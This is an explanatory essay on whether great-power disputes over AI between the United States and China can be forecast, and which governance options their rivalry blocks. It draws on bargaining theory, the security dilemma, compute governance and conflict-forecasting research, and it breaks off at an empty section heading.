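# Whether Conflicts Between Great Powers Over AI Can Be Predicted, and Which Governance Options Their Rivalry Rules Out

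## What would count as predicting a conflict over AI?

The United States and China are the main rivals over artificial intelligence (AI). Their governments compete over the chips that AI systems run on and over who builds the most capable systems, while diplomats and researchers propose rules meant to bind both countries. This rivalry raises the questions of whether disputes over AI follow patterns regular enough to forecast and which ways of governing AI it would block. The first question bears on the second because anyone who proposes an international rule for AI is relying on a prediction of how the strongest states will treat it.

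A great power is a state strong enough that no international rule on a major security matter works if that state opposes it. The term entered diplomacy around the Congress of Vienna of 1814–1815, where Austria, Britain, France, Prussia and Russia settled the affairs of Europe after the Napoleonic wars and consulted other states only on particular points. The United Nations Charter later gave the idea legal form by granting five states permanent seats and a veto in the Security Council. Scholars still disagree about which states are great powers, but the two that matter most for AI are the United States and China.

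As of December 2026, the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the most capable publicly available models. Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but these trail the leading American models by some months.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe raised both questions in *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda he wrote at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He asked what "robust predictions" researchers could make about AI races, and whether great powers would ever give a global inspection agency enough power to work. One danger he listed was that advanced AI might lead a great power to start a preventive war, either by offering a large advantage to whoever struck first or by shifting power sharply.

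### AI as a strategic technology

Governments use the word "strategic" loosely. On one common view, which underlies American export controls, a technology is strategic if armies can use it. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, found this too broad. Machine guns matter in war, but a state can buy them on the world market or make them at home without any special attention from its leaders. They proposed a formula instead:

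Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is an asset's economic or military usefulness. Externality means that its benefits or risks spill over to others, so that firms and armed services left to themselves will handle it badly from the nation's point of view. Nationalization is the degree to which one nation's share of those spillovers comes at another's expense. Because the three factors are multiplied, a low score on any one lowers the asset's strategic level. Basic medical research has large spillovers, but its strategic level stays low because rivals benefit from them as easily as friends do.

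Ding and Dafoe distinguished three ways in which such spillovers arise. In some industries, barriers to entry build up over time. Chinese makers of aircraft engines, for example, still lagged despite state support. Some technologies raise productivity across a whole economy, as railways did in the United States after 1850. Finally, some goods are essential and can be cut off by an enemy. In the First World War, the British blockade stopped Germany from importing Chilean nitrates, which it needed for explosives. Their table lists integrated circuits, which include AI chips, as a case of this kind of dependence from 1980 onwards.

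AI plausibly fits all three descriptions. Customers bring data, data improves the product, and the better product brings more customers, a cycle Dafoe noted in 2018. AI also has uses in most industries and in the armed forces, and it depends on chips that few companies can make. None of this is permanent. Ding and Dafoe stressed that an asset's strategic level depends on how fast technology spreads and on what a state is trying to achieve, so a forecast that assumes today's bottleneck will last may prove wrong.

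For now, much of the rivalry is over compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four properties that make compute easier to govern than other inputs. Large training runs need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are much harder to keep from people. Officials can count computing power and check the count. Finally, a few companies dominate several steps of the supply chain, including chip design, fabrication and the most advanced lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon. Governments can use these properties to see who is developing advanced AI and to influence who can build it. But a count of chips measures only capacity, and a developer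 with better algorithms gets more out of the same hardware.

### Rivals without a common authority

Since compute can be counted, an obvious proposal is to limit it by treaty. The United States and China would forbid anyone in their territory to use more than a fixed amount of computation to train a single AI model, and inspectors would count the chips. Even if each government would rather have both keep to the cap than neither, they might still fail to achieve that.

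The classic account of why is by the political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). No authority stands above states to enforce their agreements, so a policy that pays off if the other side cooperates may bring disaster if it does not. Jervis compared two games. In the Stag Hunt, which comes from Rousseau, hunters who stay at their posts together catch a stag and eat well, but each may run off after a rabbit if he doubts the others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma each player does best by cheating while the other cooperates. Applied to the imaginary cap, the games give one government these preferences, with 1 as the best outcome:

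| Outcome | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the cap | 1 | 2 |
| Only the rival keeps it | 2 | 1 |
| Neither keeps it | 3 | 3 |
| Only this government keeps it | 4 | 4 |

The difference between the columns matters in practice. If the AI rivalry is a Stag Hunt, each side will keep to the cap as long as it is confident the other will, and good inspection can provide that confidence. If it is a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, each side will exceed the cap whatever it expects the other to do. Repeated play helps because a side that cheats risks losing the other's cooperation later.

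States face problems that Rousseau's hunters do not. Leaders cannot bind their successors, so a rival content with the present order may become dissatisfied later. States also face a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make a rival less safe, so both arm. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could seize German colonies and trade. When Germany built its own fleet, British ministers saw it as a weapon aimed at them. Jervis observed that they were right but overlooked the threat their own fleet posed to Germany.

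Jervis also quoted a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If both built, Britain would spend a lot of money and be no better off. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. The author recommended building and never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

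According to Jervis, the factor that most intensifies the dilemma is how much a state would suffer if it were exploited (the last row of the table). American opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the United States was secure enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would mean almost certain catastrophe. Much of the disagreement about AI is similar. A cap with imperfect inspection could be acceptable to someone who believes a year in second place would be uncomfortable, but not to someone who believes it would be fatal.

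International relations theorists disagree about how far institutions can ease the problem, and realists doubt they can do much. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, argued that governments can never be sure of each other's intentions, so they must consider how much a deal gives them relative to their rivals. A deal that enriches both sides may still fail if one comes out stronger. Joseph Grieco had made a similar case in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). Fear of cheating also makes deals harder, especially over weapons, because a state that cheats can quickly shift the balance of power. Rivals do sometimes reach agreements, as the superpowers did on arms control during the Cold War. Mearsheimer thought such deals were possible when they roughly matched the existing distribution of power and addressed the worry about cheating.

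*The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (Keohane and Martin, 1995) sets out the liberal reply. It accepts that states are self-interested and that no higher authority can enforce agreements between them. But it argues that governments plan for the worst when they lack information, and that an institution that supplies reliable information lets them plan for something less extreme. Institutions can also make promises more credible and help each side repay cooperation with cooperation. The paper holds that how much relative gains matter depends on the number of major states involved and on whether military technology favours attack or defence. It cites Duncan Snidal's finding that relative gains have little effect when the shared benefits are substantial or when more than two states take part.

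The number of players in AI supports the realists' view, since only two states are near the front. Whether the shared benefits also support it is an open question. If both governments come to fear the same accident, such as losing control of a very capable system, both gain a great deal from avoiding it, and how much the other side gains matters less to each.

### Ruled out and undermined

Rivalry rules out a governance option when a great power whose consent is needed refuses to give it. It can also undermine an existing arrangement by leaving it in place but without practical effect.

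Rivalry may or may not rule out a treaty capping the compute used to train AI. It would do so if China refused to sign because it thought a cap would lock in the American lead, or if the United States refused because it thought a cap would give up that lead. Other countries could still sign, but the treaty would not limit the training runs it was meant to limit.

Now suppose that both governments sign the treaty, an agency is set up, and inspectors start work. A few years later, one government has declared its military data centres exempt. Developers in the other country have learned to split a large training run into several smaller ones, each just under the limit, and their government ignores this because it suspects its rival of worse. The treaty is still in force and neither government has withdrawn, but the largest models keep growing, so this counts as a cap undermined. Negotiators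 could also produce the same result before the treaty is signed, by setting the limit so high that no developer expects to reach it.

Claims that rivalry has undermined an agreement need more evidence than claims that it has ruled one out. Governments usually refuse an agreement openly, by voting against it or not signing it. Showing that an agreement has been undermined requires comparing conduct with the text, and the governments concerned have strong reasons to hide their conduct.

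Refusals also have causes other than rivalry. If the US Senate rejected the cap because American companies disliked it, China would have had little to do with the outcome. A government that refuses this year may also agree later, after a serious accident or a change of leader. Some options don't need a rival's consent. For example, a country can require safety tests of its own developers, and rivalry can only weaken that rule, through the fear of falling behind.

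Dafoe's agenda set out four models for an international agency, each asking more of the great powers than the one before:

- an agency that sets safety standards, which Dafoe thought almost certainly feasible;
- an agency that also checks compliance and authorises states to impose sanctions, on the pattern of the World Trade Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency;
- an agency strong enough to enforce the rules itself;
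- an agency that controls the dangerous technology and holds a monopoly on it, outside the control of any great power.

States are probably more likely to refuse the options further down the list. At the top, where states give up little, the more likely failure is that they set up a body and nobody follows its standards.

### Kinds of prediction

"A conflict over AI" is too vague to forecast. Someone might predict that a dispute will start, what form it will take (a trade restriction, sabotage, war), which side will prevail, or what settlement will follow. Success at predicting one of these implies little about the others. An observer in 1908 had good reason to expect more naval quarrels between Britain and Germany, but could not have named the year of the war, the winner or the terms of peace. Cooperation was not a reliable sign of peace either, since, as Mearsheimer noted, the great powers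 cooperated a good deal in the forty years before 1914.

Even a correct forecast of a technology can leave its political effects hard to predict. American intelligence knew of Soviet progress before the launch of Sputnik in 1957, and the Eisenhower administration, which did not want a space race, tried to persuade the public that the satellite was not very important. Dafoe recounts that within months the public reaction had reversed American technology policy and led to the founding of the research agency now called DARPA.

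A state can also prevail without fighting. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models two states that decide in each period how much to arm and whether to attack, and their arms also affect how they resolve the issues in dispute. A lead in AI could similarly improve one side's terms in bargains over other things. Both sides lose something by fighting, so anyone forecasting a war also has to explain why they would not settle.

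Forecasts also differ in logical form. A dated forecast names an event and a deadline, such as "before 1 January 2028 the United States and China will sign a binding limit on training compute". It should pass what the psychologist Philip Tetlock calls the clairvoyance test, meaning that someone who could see the future could say whether the forecast came true without asking what it meant. "Tensions over AI will worsen" fails this test. Dafoe, writing about forecasts of AI progress, added that we learn the most about a forecaster's skill from events with a chance near 50 per cent, and little when an event with a chance below 1 per cent doesn't happen. Because war between great powers is rare, a forecaster who says "no war this year" every year will build up an excellent record without needing any skill.

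A conditional forecast says that if X happens, Y becomes likelier. In symbols, P(Y | X) is greater than P(Y | not X), where P(Y | X) means the probability of Y given X. Knowing this does not yield a date, because the overall chance of Y also depends on the chance of X:

P(Y) = P(Y | X) × P(X) + P(Y | not X) × P(not X)

Two analysts can agree completely about how rivals behave and still give very different forecasts because they disagree about the technology. Suppose, using invented numbers, that both put the chance of sabotage at 60 per cent if a rival makes a sudden breakthrough and 10 per cent if it doesn't. If one analyst gives the breakthrough a 20 per cent chance, their overall forecast of sabotage is 20 per cent. If the other gives it an 80 per cent chance, theirs is 50 per cent.

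Dafoe's agenda contains a good specimen of the conditional kind. Cooperation on advanced AI, Dafoe conjectured, is likelier when:

1. both sides see a strong interest in agreement;
2. they otherwise trust each other;
3. they agree on what compliance consists of;
4. each can verify compliance easily, publicly and fast;
5. being cheated would do limited harm, for instance because a cheat would need a long time to gain a decisive advantage;
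6. the temptation to cheat is otherwise low.

Dafoe thought AI unpromising on the last four. He thought it might do better on the first if governments came to see the dangers of an unrestrained race, and on the second because relations between China and the West were, in 2018, fairly cooperative by the standards of past arms races. Relations are now less cooperative, and Washington restricts China's access to advanced chips. There is less trust than there was, but that doesn't undermine the conjecture that trust may help.

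Conditional forecasts are easier to defend than dated ones, and sometimes too easy to defend. In 1990 Mearsheimer wrote that without the Soviet threat the United States would probably abandon the European continent and that NATO might then disintegrate. He also expected the European Community to weaken. The Soviet Union collapsed the following year, and in 1995 Keohane and Martin pointed out that both organisations were taking in new members. They complained that Mearsheimer had since moved to a broader claim, that institutions have minimal influence on states, which is much harder to prove wrong. The 1990 forecast was specific enough to be wrong, but Mearsheimer had said "likely", and a single case can neither confirm nor refute a statement about likelihood. Testing such a statement takes many cases, and disputes over AI are still few, so for now the evidence has to come from the much longer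 record of disputes between states over other things.

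## How well have disputes between states been predicted?

The statistical study of war began with Lewis Fry Richardson, whose *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels* listed more than 300 wars between 1820 and 1949. The political scientist J. David Singer founded the Correlates of War Project at the University of Michigan in 1963, and its datasets became the standard for research on conflict between states (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, 2013). One of its main units is the militarised interstate dispute, which *Not All Bonds Are Created Equal* (2025) defines as a set of incidents in which governments deliberately and openly threaten, display or use force against each other. An open threat to bomb a data centre would meet that definition but a ban on chip exports doesn't, so the record covers only the most dangerous part of the AI rivalry.

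### Who prevails

The obvious forecast is that the stronger side will win. Most researchers measure strength with an index that averages a state's share of six world totals: military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, energy consumption, population and urban population. They then compare the two sides using a capability ratio. If one state has an index of 0.15 and its opponent 0.05, the first state's ratio is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.05), or 0.75.

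Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that this ratio predicts the outcomes of militarised disputes barely better than random guessing. They then built a replacement, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score, from the same underlying data. According to their replication data, they filled gaps in the historical figures by statistical estimation, trained a group of machine-learning models on the completed datasets, and combined the models' predictions. The models could use each component separately, so they could give soldiers, for instance, more weight in some disputes than in others. The score is a set of probabilities for how a dispute between two given states would end.

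The new score predicted outcomes about ten times better than the ratio did. The ratio predicted them very poorly, though, so the new score still leaves a lot unpredicted. Both measures use the same data, so part of the ratio's failure must come from its formula.

Some of the factors that decide a dispute aren't in the data. Steinback and Childs (2023), in *The Deficiency of Disparity*, examined the Russo-Japanese War, the recent war in Afghanistan and the war in Ukraine, in which an outmatched side won or forced a stalemate. They attributed much of this to particular political and military circumstances, such as how much force the stronger side could use at a distance. The data also have a selection problem, because a government that expects to lose badly will often give way before anyone threatens force. The recorded disputes are therefore disproportionately those in which both sides thought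 they had a chance.

The standard index of national capabilities includes steel but not chips. An analyst could replace it with each country's share of the world's compute and forecast that the side with more will get its way. That forecast may be right, but it has the same form as one based on the capability ratio, and there have been too few disputes over AI to test it.

### Whether a dispute begins

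Two old theories make opposite predictions about when states fight. According to balance-of-power theory, equal strength keeps the peace because neither side can impose its will. In power transition theory, equality is dangerous because it tends to come when a dissatisfied rising state catches up with the leading one. Writers on the United States and China often cite power transition theory.

*The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online guide to the statistics of conflict, tests balance-of-power theory and power transition theory on country pairs from 1816 to 2014. Relatively stronger states start more confrontations, which supports balance-of-power theory. But confrontations, whoever starts them, are less common between countries with a bigger imbalance of power, which supports power transition theory. The author admits to not knowing why the two results support different theories.

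The effect is tiny in both tests. The first model's coefficients imply that doubling a state's relative power raises its odds of starting a confrontation by about 6 per cent, while being neighbours multiplies the odds by about 23. More refined work hasn't settled the matter, and *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) still reports no consensus on whether parity or preponderance is more likely to set off a dispute.

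A better measure of power can change the findings again. Carroll and Kenkel put their score into an earlier analysis by William Reed and colleagues and found, contrary to the original conclusion, that conflict was always most likely when the state with the fewest benefits from the existing order had most of the power. If that holds, a forecaster should pay less attention to whether China has caught up and more to whether its share of benefits matches its strength, although benefits are even harder to measure than power.

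The effect of relative power in the first test was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such a strong association. With enough cases, even a trivial effect can be significant. In *The perils of policy by p-value* (2010), Michael Ward, Brian Greenhill and Kristin Bakke argued that conflict researchers had produced many significant results but little accurate guidance on when conflicts would start. They objected in particular to policy advice that relies on significance and ignores how well the model predicts.

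Ward and colleagues later gave a demonstration using one of the most cited articles on civil war, by James Fearon and David Laitin. They took its model, fitted to data up to 1999, and used it to forecast the civil wars that began between 2000 and 2009. For each country the probability accumulated from year to year until a war broke out. The number of wars the model caught depended on how high a probability counted as an alarm:

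| Alarm threshold | Outbreaks caught, out of 33 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0 |
| 30% | 3 | 26 |
| 10% | 15 | 256 |
| 5% | 21 | 508 |

At the 10 per cent threshold, about 95 per cent of the alarms were false. Ward and colleagues said this did not discredit Fearon and Laitin's work, which was meant to explain civil wars, not forecast them. But the result shows that well-established causes of war can be a poor guide to where the next one will start.

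### Scoring forecasts of rare events

The usual way to score forecasts that come as probabilities is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability given, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster who answers 50 per cent to every question scores 0.25 on each.

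The Brier score squares errors so that forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper". A rule that simply awarded forecasters the probability they placed on whatever happened, with higher scores better, would reward exaggeration. *Scores FAQ*, from the public forecasting website Metaculus, illustrates this with a fair die. The true chance of rolling a six is about 17 per cent, but under this rule a forecaster who says 17 per cent would score 0.72 on average, while one who says 5 per cent would score 0.80.

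Even a proper rule works less well for war, because war is so rare. In an invented example with numbers that favour the model, 100 of 100,000 country-pair years (each one pair of countries in one year) contain a war. The model correctly flags 90 of the wars and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 99,900 peaceful years.

- Real alarms: 90
- False alarms: 5% × 99,900 = 4,995
- Total alarms: 5,085

Only about one in 57 of the model's alarms is correct. Always predicting peace would be right in 99.9 per cent of cases, compared with about 95 per cent for the model. For half its alarms to be correct, the model would have to flag fewer than one peaceful year in a thousand.

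Using this model barely improves the Brier score. Giving every pair the same 0.1 per cent chance of war every year scores 0.000999. The best use of the model's alarms is to give each flagged year its true chance of 1.8 per cent and every other year about 0.01 per cent. This scores 0.000984, an improvement of only 1.5 per cent, although the model caught nine wars out of ten. The civil war forecasts above show the same effect in real data. Ward and colleagues' figures imply about 1,310 country-years, so a forecaster who gave every country a zero chance of civil war would have scored about 0.025, slightly better than the model's 0.029.

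An alarm that is usually false can still be useful. In the invented example, it raises the estimated chance of war almost eighteenfold, from 0.1 to 1.8 per cent, which might justify a phone call or a visit by a mediator. It would be a bad reason to mobilise, because the security dilemma means that a government that armed in response to every alarm could cause some of the wars it feared.

### Early-warning systems

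Forecasters do better on easier questions, such as whether a country will have any conflict, new or continuing. In 2011 Håvard Hegre and colleagues forecast which countries would have an internal armed conflict of either kind in each year up to 2050. *Predicting Armed Conflict, 2010–2050* reports that their method, tested seven to nine years ahead with an alarm threshold of 30 per cent, correctly predicted 79 per cent of conflicts and gave false alarms for 8.5 per cent of peaceful cases. About 15 per cent of countries had such a conflict in 2009, so those rates give about 12 correct alarms and 7 false ones per hundred countries, a far better ratio than in the civil war test. Most of the improvement probably comes from the easier question, since conflicts often last for years and a country at war now is likely to be at war later.

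*Can We Predict Armed Conflict?* compares those forecasts with what happened from 2010 to 2018 and judges them reasonably accurate, more so for major conflicts than for minor ones, though they missed some important regional shifts. According to *Can We Predict Civil War?*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), the forecasts gave the United States about a 10 per cent chance of civil war in each year since 2010. One country's record isn't enough to test that figure, but researchers could check whether conflict occurred in about a tenth of all cases given a 10 per cent chance.

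Researchers at Uppsala University and PRIO run VIEWS, the best-known current forecasting system. It forecasts violence month by month up to three years ahead, and its forecasts for Africa and the Middle East go down to small squares on the map. Researchers benchmark many newer models against it. One of these, in *The Currents of Conflict* (2025), uses only the past pattern of violence in each place and its surroundings. Over a three-year window, only the best VIEWS ensemble beat it, by a small margin and using far more data.

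The first score reported for that model, 0.93, is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen violent case above a randomly chosen peaceful one. The second, 0.27, is its average precision, which measures how many of the cases near the top of its risk list turn out to be violent, with 1 being a perfect score. The second score is much lower because violence is rare. When nearly every square is peaceful, even a good ranking puts many peaceful squares near the top. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) reports an average precision of 0.30 for violence involving a state, using a newer model called HydraNet. HydraNet and VIEWS both clearly beat a forecast of no change, although that forecast remains partly competitive on the Brier score.

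VIEWS also runs public competitions. In the 2023/24 competition, 13 teams used 23 models to forecast deaths in armed conflict from July 2024 to June 2025, according to PRIO. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) describes the simple benchmarks the organisers compared them with. One always forecast zero deaths, and another used a country's figures for the past 12 months as the range of possible outcomes. Entrants had to give probabilities for a range of outcomes because, as Hegre, Vesco, Colaresi and colleagues (2025) argue in the published article, a single best guess hides the small chance of catastrophic escalation. This is especially relevant to great powers, for whom such escalation is unlikely but matters more than any other outcome.

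An earlier competition had entrants predict the change in the number of deaths, which is harder. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can Be Partially Lifted* reports that models beat a baseline over several months. The most successful models used the tendency of conflicts to recur and to cluster in space. PRIO still expected performance to reach a limit.

Forecasters can predict fairly well which places will still be violent in several years, but they cannot predict turning points well. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which compares another new model with live VIEWS forecasts, uses a six-month horizon on the grounds that 12 months is probably too far ahead to predict how violence will rise and fall. The World's *Big data may predict where — but not when* (2019) describes research on Indonesia and Colombia that reached a similar conclusion. The models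 predicted timing just as badly with all the data as with only the first couple of years, so the researchers doubted that more data would help.

In *Predicting armed conflict*, an essay in *Science*, Cederman and Weidmann (2017) tried to debunk myths about forecasting violence while acknowledging real progress. They thought prediction was possible only within a very limited scope. According to the University of Konstanz's summary, *Essay in Science on conflict prediction*, their main reasons for caution were that history is too complex and the data are too few and too poor. The political scientist Erik Gartzke goes further, arguing that war is unpredictable in principle.

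Very little of this success carries over to the United States and China. The most useful predictor in these systems is recent violence in the same place, and the two countries have not fought each other since the Korean War. A system trained on civil wars in Africa and the Middle East would estimate a very low risk of fighting between them, which is probably correct for any given month. But it would have almost no relevant data for estimating whether a dispute over AI had raised that risk.

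### The 90 per cent claim

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, developed a forecasting model that a declassified US Central Intelligence Agency assessment rated 90 per cent accurate. Its first success came in 1979, when it correctly predicted that Charan Singh would become India's next prime minister, which few experts expected, and that his government would soon collapse.

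The model forecasts the outcome of a negotiation. Experts on the dispute list everyone with influence over it and place each of them on a scale of possible outcomes. They also estimate how much influence each has and how much each cares. Suppose that a government is deciding how strict a limit on AI training it would accept, from 0 (no limit) to 100 (a very strict one), and that the experts supply these invented figures:

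| Actor | Preferred outcome | Influence | How much it cares | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence ministry | 0 | 50 | 0.8 | 40 |
| Leader's office | 30 | 60 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Foreign ministry | 80 | 30 | 0.5 | 15 |

The weights add up to 85. Counting up from the bottom of the scale, the halfway point of 42.5 falls within the weight of the leader's office, so the first estimate is that office's position, 30. The model then simulates rounds of bargaining in which actors press one another to change position, and recalculates the estimate. A later version, from about 2005, handles several issues at once and allows for coercion.

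This would be a useful tool for predicting which AI governance options great powers would block, since it deals with settlements as well as war. But it is hard to judge the 90 per cent hit rate without knowing how often an experienced analyst would have been right on the same questions. If nine in ten of them had an obvious answer, 90 per cent would be unimpressive. Bueno de Mesquita has published dozens of forecasts in academic journals, which counts in his favour, but he has never released his models in full, so outsiders can't test them on their own questions. It is also hard to separate the model's contribution from that of the experts, because knowing what every faction wants, and how much it matters to each of them, is most of what a forecast requires.

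### Human and machine forecasters

Experts without such a model have a poor record. From the 1980s onwards, Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who made a living commenting on politics and economics, and he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On average, their forecasts were little better than chance and less accurate than simple statistical rules that extended recent trends.

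Later results were more encouraging. Between 2011 and 2015 an American intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament on world events. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers' team, the Good Judgment Project, won it. In *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017) concluded from such tournaments that some people are consistently more accurate than others, so their success isn't all luck, and that combining many people's forecasts in the right way improves accuracy further.

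One recommended method is to average log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p) for a forecast probability p, and to give some forecasters more weight than others. If two equally weighted forecasters say 90 and 99 per cent, the ordinary average is 94.5 per cent, but the log-odds average is about 97 per cent. The method treats the gap between 90 and 99 per cent as larger than the gap between 50 and 59, which makes sense because moving from 90 to 99 cuts the chance of being wrong from 10 per cent to 1 per cent.

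Forecasting tournaments can identify good forecasters because they include many questions that resolve soon, but the questions people most want answered about AI are few and slow to resolve. Suppose one forecaster gives a 2 per cent chance of a binding US-Chinese limit on training compute before 2028, and another gives 10 per cent. If there is no such limit, their Brier scores will be 0.0004 and 0.01. The first forecaster's lower score is better, but that forecaster may still have been too confident. A good record on other questions is a reason to listen to a forecaster on this one, though the reason is weaker when the questions are less alike.

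Language models have also been tested on forecasts of this kind. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) asked leading models for probabilities about an ongoing war, without giving them access to later events. The score was 1 minus the average gap between forecast and outcome. The models averaged 0.72, with individual models ranging from 0.63 to 0.75. Answering 50 per cent to every question would have scored 0.50. However, this scoring rule rewards exaggeration, as in the die example, and the researchers acknowledge that answers such as 95 or 100 per cent can inflate a model's score.

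The models' reliability varied more between types of question than between models. They were more reliable at tracing the consequences of events through a structure they could follow than at judging what the parties intended. In the AI rivalry, how a tighter chip ban would affect Chinese developers is the first type of question, and whether China's leaders would accept a cap on training compute is mostly the second. Understanding why governments turn down settlements that would leave them better off helps in forecasting that decision.

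## Why do rivals fight when a bargain would cost less?

Most wars end in a settlement, and both sides would have done better to accept the same terms without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, called this the central puzzle about war. Some leaders are irrational, and some start wars whose harm falls on other people, but Fearon wanted to know why a rational government acting for its whole country would ever fight. He found the usual answers incomplete. The lack of a world government explains why nothing stops states from fighting, but not why they choose such a destructive way to settle a dispute. It also isn't enough that each side expects to gain from a war, since a deal might give both more.

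### The bargaining range

Suppose states A and B both want something worth 1 in total, such as a territory or the world's output of advanced chips. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and otherwise B does. The war costs A an amount a and B an amount b. On average, A gets p − a from a war and B gets 1 − p − b.

Now let a peaceful deal give A a share x and B the rest. A prefers the deal to war if x is more than p − a. B prefers it if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − b, which is the same as x being less than p + b. Both prefer it when

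p − a < x < p + b

The bargaining range is the set of peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. If A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 1, and each side would suffer war losses of 0.1, the range runs from 0.5 to 0.7 for A's share. A deal that gives A 0.6 and B 0.4 leaves both better off than war, from which A could expect 0.5 and B 0.3.

The range is as wide as the two sides' costs added together, so it exists whenever war costs anything. If A grows stronger, the range moves but doesn't narrow. If A's chance of winning rose to 80 per cent, for example, the range would run from 0.7 to 0.9. B would have to concede more, but a deal would still be possible.

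The result assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling with their countries (Fearon thought Hitler a possible exception) and that the two sides can divide whatever they are disputing. Fearon doubted that many stakes are truly indivisible, because governments can pay each other or link one issue to another, and Mafia families have drawn lots for construction contracts. Powell (2006) argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that even if only one side can have the prize, the two could hold a lottery with the same odds as the war and avoid the damage of fighting. The obstacle is that the loser could refuse to accept the result.

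### Reasons to bluff

A deal can fail because both sides expect to win. Suppose A thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of winning, B thinks it has an 80 per cent chance, and war would cost each side a tenth of the value of what they are fighting over. A will insist on at least 0.8 of it and B on at least 0.7, so no split can satisfy both. Fearon argued that two fully rational governments could disagree this way only if each knew something the other did not, such as the quality of its own weapons. They could resolve the disagreement by sharing this information, but they have reasons to mislead each other. A weak state gains from looking strong, and a strong state may need to hide how it plans to win.

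Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put the chances at about even, provided Japan attacked at once. Japan had good intelligence on the Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. It couldn't use this knowledge to win concessions, because Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims of strength, and revealing the plan of attack would have ruined it.

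Governments can also misjudge how willing a rival is to fight. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military action against Serbia. German leaders discounted the warning because they expected Russia to say this whether or not it meant it. A warning becomes credible when the government does something a bluffer would be unwilling to do, such as mobilising troops or staking its reputation in public. But these steps also make it harder to back down, so they can help cause a war.

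### Promises that a stronger state would break

Governments that know everything relevant about each other can still fail to agree, because a state cannot bind itself to keep a bargain that it will later be strong enough to break. This is called a commitment problem.

Suppose two states divide a good worth 1 in each of two periods, and one of them is in decline. A war now would fix the shares for both periods. The declining state has a 60 per cent chance of winning everything and would lose 0.1 by fighting, so war is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1 to it. If it keeps the peace, its rival can give it at most the whole good now, worth 1. Later the rival will be stronger and will concede only what the declining state could then get by fighting, which is its later chance of winning minus 0.1.

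| | Later chance of winning: 10% | Later chance of winning: 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Most it can get now in peace | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| What the risen rival concedes later | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Total from peace | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Total from war now | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Choice | Attack | Settle |

When the declining state's chance of winning a war later is 10 per cent, it attacks now, even though both sides would do better by splitting the good 60–40 in both periods. That split would give the declining state 1.2 and its rival 0.8, while war gives them 1.1 and 0.7, assuming war also costs the rival 0.1. But both sides know that once the rival has risen, it will have no reason to keep handing over 0.6.

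The outcome also depends on how much the rival concedes once it has risen. In the same case, the rival would still rather give up as much as 0.2 than fight, and the declining state would not attack if it could count on getting more than 0.1.

Fearon pointed out that a declining state may attack even if it does not fear a later attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger. In 1914, the growth of Russian military power alarmed German leaders. Even without invading anyone, a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans and threatened the stability of Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia could have promised not to, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon thought this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but did not cause the war by itself.

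Powell traced several kinds of war to the same cause, a large and rapid shift in power, and calculated how large the shift must be. When states care almost as much about the future as about the present, the declining side fights if

D × (1 − d) > d

where D is the rise in the rival's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the stakes that war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If it would destroy half or more, no rise is enough, because D cannot exceed 1. A nuclear war between the United States and China would surely pass that mark, so on this reckoning neither government would knowingly choose one to stop the other's AI programme. A leader might still begin with something smaller and expect it to stay small.

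A first-strike advantage creates a similar difficulty. In the first example, suppose A's chance of winning is 75 per cent if it attacks first and 45 per cent if it waits. A will keep a deal only if it gets more than 0.65, and B only if A gets less than 0.55, so no deal can hold. Fearon thought cases this extreme were rare. More often, a first-strike advantage narrows the range of deals both sides would keep, which leaves less room for error in the bargaining.

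### How AI changes the bargain

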